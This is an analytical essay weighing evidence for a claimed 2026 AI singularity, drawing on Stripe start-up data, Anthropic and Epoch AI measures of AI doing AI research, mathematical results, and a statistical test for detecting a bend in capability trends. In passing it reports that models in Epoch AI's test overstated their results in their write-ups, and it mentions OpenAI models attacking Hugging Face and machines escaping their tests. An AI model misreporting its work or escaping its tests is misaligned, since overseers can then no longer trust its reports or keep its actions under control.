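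Marginal Revolution's *More firms more dynamism* (2026) provides a longer record. The share of new Stripe businesses that took in a million dollars within a year was about three times as high for those that joined in 2025 as for those that joined in 2019, and about 30 per cent higher than for those that joined in 2023. The share therefore rose by about 23 per cent a year between 2019 and 2023 but by only 14 per cent a year between 2023 and 2025, so growth on this measure had been slowing before the supposed singularity began.

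Stripe's customers are also an unusual group. The company admits that they grow faster than the economy partly because innovative businesses are more likely to choose Stripe, and says its customers include 88 per cent of the *Forbes* list of fifty leading AI companies. Business formation across the United States set a record every month from January to May, but PYMNTS's *Business Applications Jump 24% as AI Lowers Startup Costs* reports a rise only about half as large as Stripe's increase in sign-ups. Kahn cites an analysis of census data that found 20 per cent more one-person firms since 2025 and almost no change in the number of larger ones.

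More one-person firms need not mean more production. If five people leave a company and each starts a business doing the same work as before, the country has five more firms and the same output. *Stripe's "Singularity" and the Divergence from Adyen*, from the investors' newsletter MBI Deep Dives, compares Stripe with Adyen, a rival payments company that has developed differently. A change in the whole economy should show up at both companies, though less clearly if they serve different kinds of customers.

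Atlas's market share gives Stripe's claim some support. Atlas formed 25 per cent of new Delaware corporations according to Stripe's annual letter in February, and "over a quarter" according to the August letter. If Atlas's numbers doubled while its share hardly changed, most of the increase came from a general surge in new Delaware corporations, not from customers who would otherwise have used another service. Most ambitious American start-ups incorporate in Delaware, so the surge is probably real in that small part of the economy.

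The chart that Collison showed in April gives another reason for caution. It starts in 2019 and shows the number of new businesses jumping at the start of the pandemic. He remarked that it "never went back to baseline", yet superhuman machines did not cause that increase. The rise of 2026 looks more like a change of slope, and a plausible cause is cheap AI tools that let one person do the work of several. Such tools could produce the same rise even if they never improved again.

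### How much AI research AI does

New firms are a distant effect of AI, whereas Good's theory is about the work of building AI. The best figures on that work come from Anthropic. Shivam reports that by July 2026 Claude was writing more than 80 per cent of the code that Anthropic added to its main software.

Even if Claude writes most of the code, the whole task may go less than twice as fast. Suppose engineers used to spend five hours of a ten-hour task writing code, and Claude now does 80 per cent of that part instantly. The task takes six hours, so work goes 1.67 times as fast. If Claude wrote every line, the task would still take five hours. Claude's share of the code can't rise above 100 per cent, so it can't by itself show that progress is accelerating without limit. It does show that the way people build AI has already changed greatly.

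Anthropic also measured how much its models could speed up a piece of code that trains an AI system. Claude Mythos Preview made the code about 52 times as fast on average, compared with about four times for a skilled human. The size of the difference depends partly on how slow the code was to begin with. In another experiment, Claude agents worked on an open problem in AI safety. They closed 97 per cent of the gap between a weak result and the best possible one, while two human researchers had closed 23 per cent in about a week. People had chosen the problem and written the scoring rules.

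In October the research group Epoch AI published a much harder test, *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* AI models had to invent a training method as good as one that human researchers had recently found and the models had never seen. Each model could run thousands of dollars' worth of experiments. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 15 per cent of the human method's gain, and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 achieved 2 per cent. Both models' write-ups overstated what they had done.

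Differences between the tasks may explain why AI closed 97 per cent of the gap in Anthropic's experiment but only 2 per cent in Epoch AI's. In Anthropic's experiment, people had decided where to look and how to measure success, and the agents could try one variation after another. In Epoch AI's, the hard part was thinking of a promising idea. Anthropic made the same distinction when it reported that large gaps persist in its models' judgement about which goals to choose, and it said that recursive self-improvement was "not inevitable". Axios likewise reported in August that people still select the research goals.

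Neither experiment can show a turning point, because each measures performance at only one date. A score of 15 per cent in October 2026 might fall in the middle of a long, slow rise or at the start of a very short one. Repeating the test would help, but when Epoch AI tried this with two newer models, both already had information about the human method. They did better than the earlier models but did not fully solve the task. Once the answer is in the training data, the task no longer tests invention, so a series of comparable scores requires new discoveries of equal difficulty.

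Rates of progress give more direct evidence. The strongest sign of acceleration in the 2026 figures is METR's finding that progress at Anthropic nearly doubled in speed from October 2025. The Business Times' *The end might be nigh. Here, have some Anthropic shares* (2026) adds that more computing power could not explain the change, and METR attributed most of it to AI helping with the research, the cause that Good's theory requires. But the finding covers only one company, and an intelligence explosion requires the speed to keep rising. A single rise is what one would expect when a useful tool spreads through a workplace.

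The change at Anthropic also doesn't match Stripe's date for the singularity. It began three months before that date, and four months after Altman wrote in his essay that the event horizon had already passed.

Model release dates show how misleading a short run of acceleration can be. Anthropic took 444 days to get from Claude 3 Opus to Claude Opus 4, then 186 days to its next leading model, then 73, according to figures from *Forbes* that Shivam cites. Each gap was about two-fifths of the one before. If that had continued, Anthropic would have released infinitely many models within about seven more weeks. Instead, the series looked hyperbolic for three gaps and then flattened out, and the gaps in 2026 have averaged about 60 days. Version numbers are also partly a marketing decision.

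### Faster science

Clark's criterion was that AI would speed up science as a whole. The best evidence for this comes from mathematics. In July a mathematician working with Claude Fable 5 found a counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture, which had been open for decades. Kahn reports that in October OpenAI released 722 papers, written by an unreleased model, on more than 370 open problems.

That is a jump in published results, but part of it comes from the way OpenAI published them. A company that saves up its results and releases them on one day will produce a jump even if the machine found them at a steady pace. The time people will need to understand the proofs, months or perhaps years, is more telling. If the singularity means that technology changes things faster than people can follow, this small part of the world met that description in October.

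Other sciences still have to wait for experiments. Clark expects the whole pace of science to rise "in the coming years", so most of the acceleration he describes is still a forecast.

He also gave an economic version, an extreme case modelled by economists at Anthropic in which American output rises from about 31 trillion dollars to about 44 trillion by 2030. Output would grow by about 9.4 per cent a year, several times the usual rate. It would still take nearly eight years to double, whereas in Hanson's preferred model the next growth mode doubles it about every two weeks. The singularity in Clark's lecture would therefore be modest by the standards of the older theories.

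### Has anyone lost the ability to foresee?

Stripe told its investors that the world was "becoming harder to predict", and that many predictions by wise people had already proved wrong. Clark called his lecture "Inside the Event Horizon". If forecasts had suddenly become worse, that would be the loss of foresight Vinge had in mind.

Neither offered a record of forecasts as evidence. Wise people have been wrong about AI in every decade since the 1950s, usually because they expected too much too soon, so a list of failed predictions from 2025 means little without a similar list from 2015 to compare it with.

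The people who announce the singularity still make forecasts. Clark gives a probability for the end of 2028 and cites a figure for output in 2030. Altman has named March 2028. Stripe bought another company for more than 8 billion dollars based on what it expects businesses to need. These forecasts may all be wrong, but people who believed the future had become unknowable would have no reason to make them.

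OpenAI did not expect its models to attack Hugging Face, and the October papers shook mathematicians. But being surprised by when something happens is weaker than being unable to imagine it. For decades before 2026, forecasters had discussed both machines that escape from their tests and machines that prove theorems.

### How long it takes to recognise a bend

The Epoch Capabilities Index is the nearest thing to a general measure of AI progress. Epoch AI combines scores from many benchmarks into one scale, so it can compare models that were tested on different benchmarks. In September 2026, it estimated that the best score had risen by about 14 points a year since September 2024. In November, Claude Fable 5.2 scored 174, five points above the previous record, held by GPT-6 Astra. Epoch AI noted that this beat the earlier trend.

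Five points is a little over four months of progress at the old rate. One score above the line could be a jump, the first sign of a steeper slope, or an unusually good model that later ones will not improve on for a while. GPT-6.2 Astra roughly matched that score about a week later, which makes a measurement fluke less likely, but two scores so close in time are almost no evidence about the slope.

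The September figure doesn't fit well with Stripe's date. If progress had become 50% faster on 1 January, the best score would have been about five points above the earlier trend line by September. But Epoch AI was still describing the whole period with a single rate.

How many later scores would settle the matter depends on how much the slope has changed and how widely scores scatter around the trend. Suppose the slope rises on a known date, and call the extra gain by each new record d. The first record after the bend is then d above the old line on average, the second is 2d above it, the third 3d, and so on. If individual records typically miss the trend by s points, the strength of the evidence after n records is

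z = (d/s) × √(1² + 2² + … + n²)

Detecting a real bend 80% of the time, with a 5% false-alarm rate, requires z to reach about 2.8.

For example, if the index speeds up from 14 points a year to 21, with a new record every two months and a typical scatter of 3 points, each record gains an extra 1.17 points. z is 0.4 after one record, 1.5 after three, and 2.9 after five. Five records take ten months. The table gives the number of records needed for other cases.

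| New slope (old slope: 14 points a year) | Scatter of 1.5 points | Scatter of 3 points | Scatter of 6 points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15.4 (10 per cent faster) | 10 | 16 | 25 |
| 21 (half as fast again) | 3 | 5 | 9 |
| 28 (twice as fast) | 2 | 3 | 5 |

With moderate scatter, a doubling of speed becomes visible within half a year, but a 10% increase takes more than two and a half years to show. Waiting helps a great deal because the gap between the two lines keeps widening while the scatter stays the same.

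Stripe is better placed to detect a speed-up than anyone who studies AI models, since it gets a new figure every month from thousands of businesses. If growth in sign-ups had risen from 20 to 50 per cent a year, and monthly figures typically differed from the trend by 5 per cent, about six months of data would be enough to detect the change. Stripe had seven complete months of data when it wrote to its investors, and Collison had three when he announced day 119.

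The formula makes the evidence for a bend look stronger than it is, for three reasons. It treats the old trend as exactly known, although two years of scores leave some doubt about it. It treats each record as independent, but a company's successive models share data and methods, so one good idea can lift several in a row. It also assumes that someone chose the date of the bend beforehand, but people usually look through their charts first and then pick the date and the measure that stand out. A company that tracks twenty unrelated measures, each with a one-in-twenty chance of a false alarm, has a 64 per cent chance of at least one. Stripe saw many of its measures rise together, which is more convincing than a rise in one, though measures of the same customers are far from unrelated.

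It takes even longer to tell a lasting change of slope from a single jump. After a jump, every later record is above the old line by the same amount, while after a change of slope the gap keeps growing. In the example with a slope of 21 and a scatter of 3 points, five records are enough to show that something has changed, but it takes nine to show that the line has become steeper and not just shifted upwards. If Claude Fable 5.2 marked the start of a steeper slope in November 2026, the ninth record would arrive in about May 2028. By then, according to the AI Futures Project's latest forecast, a superhuman AI researcher would already have been at work for months.
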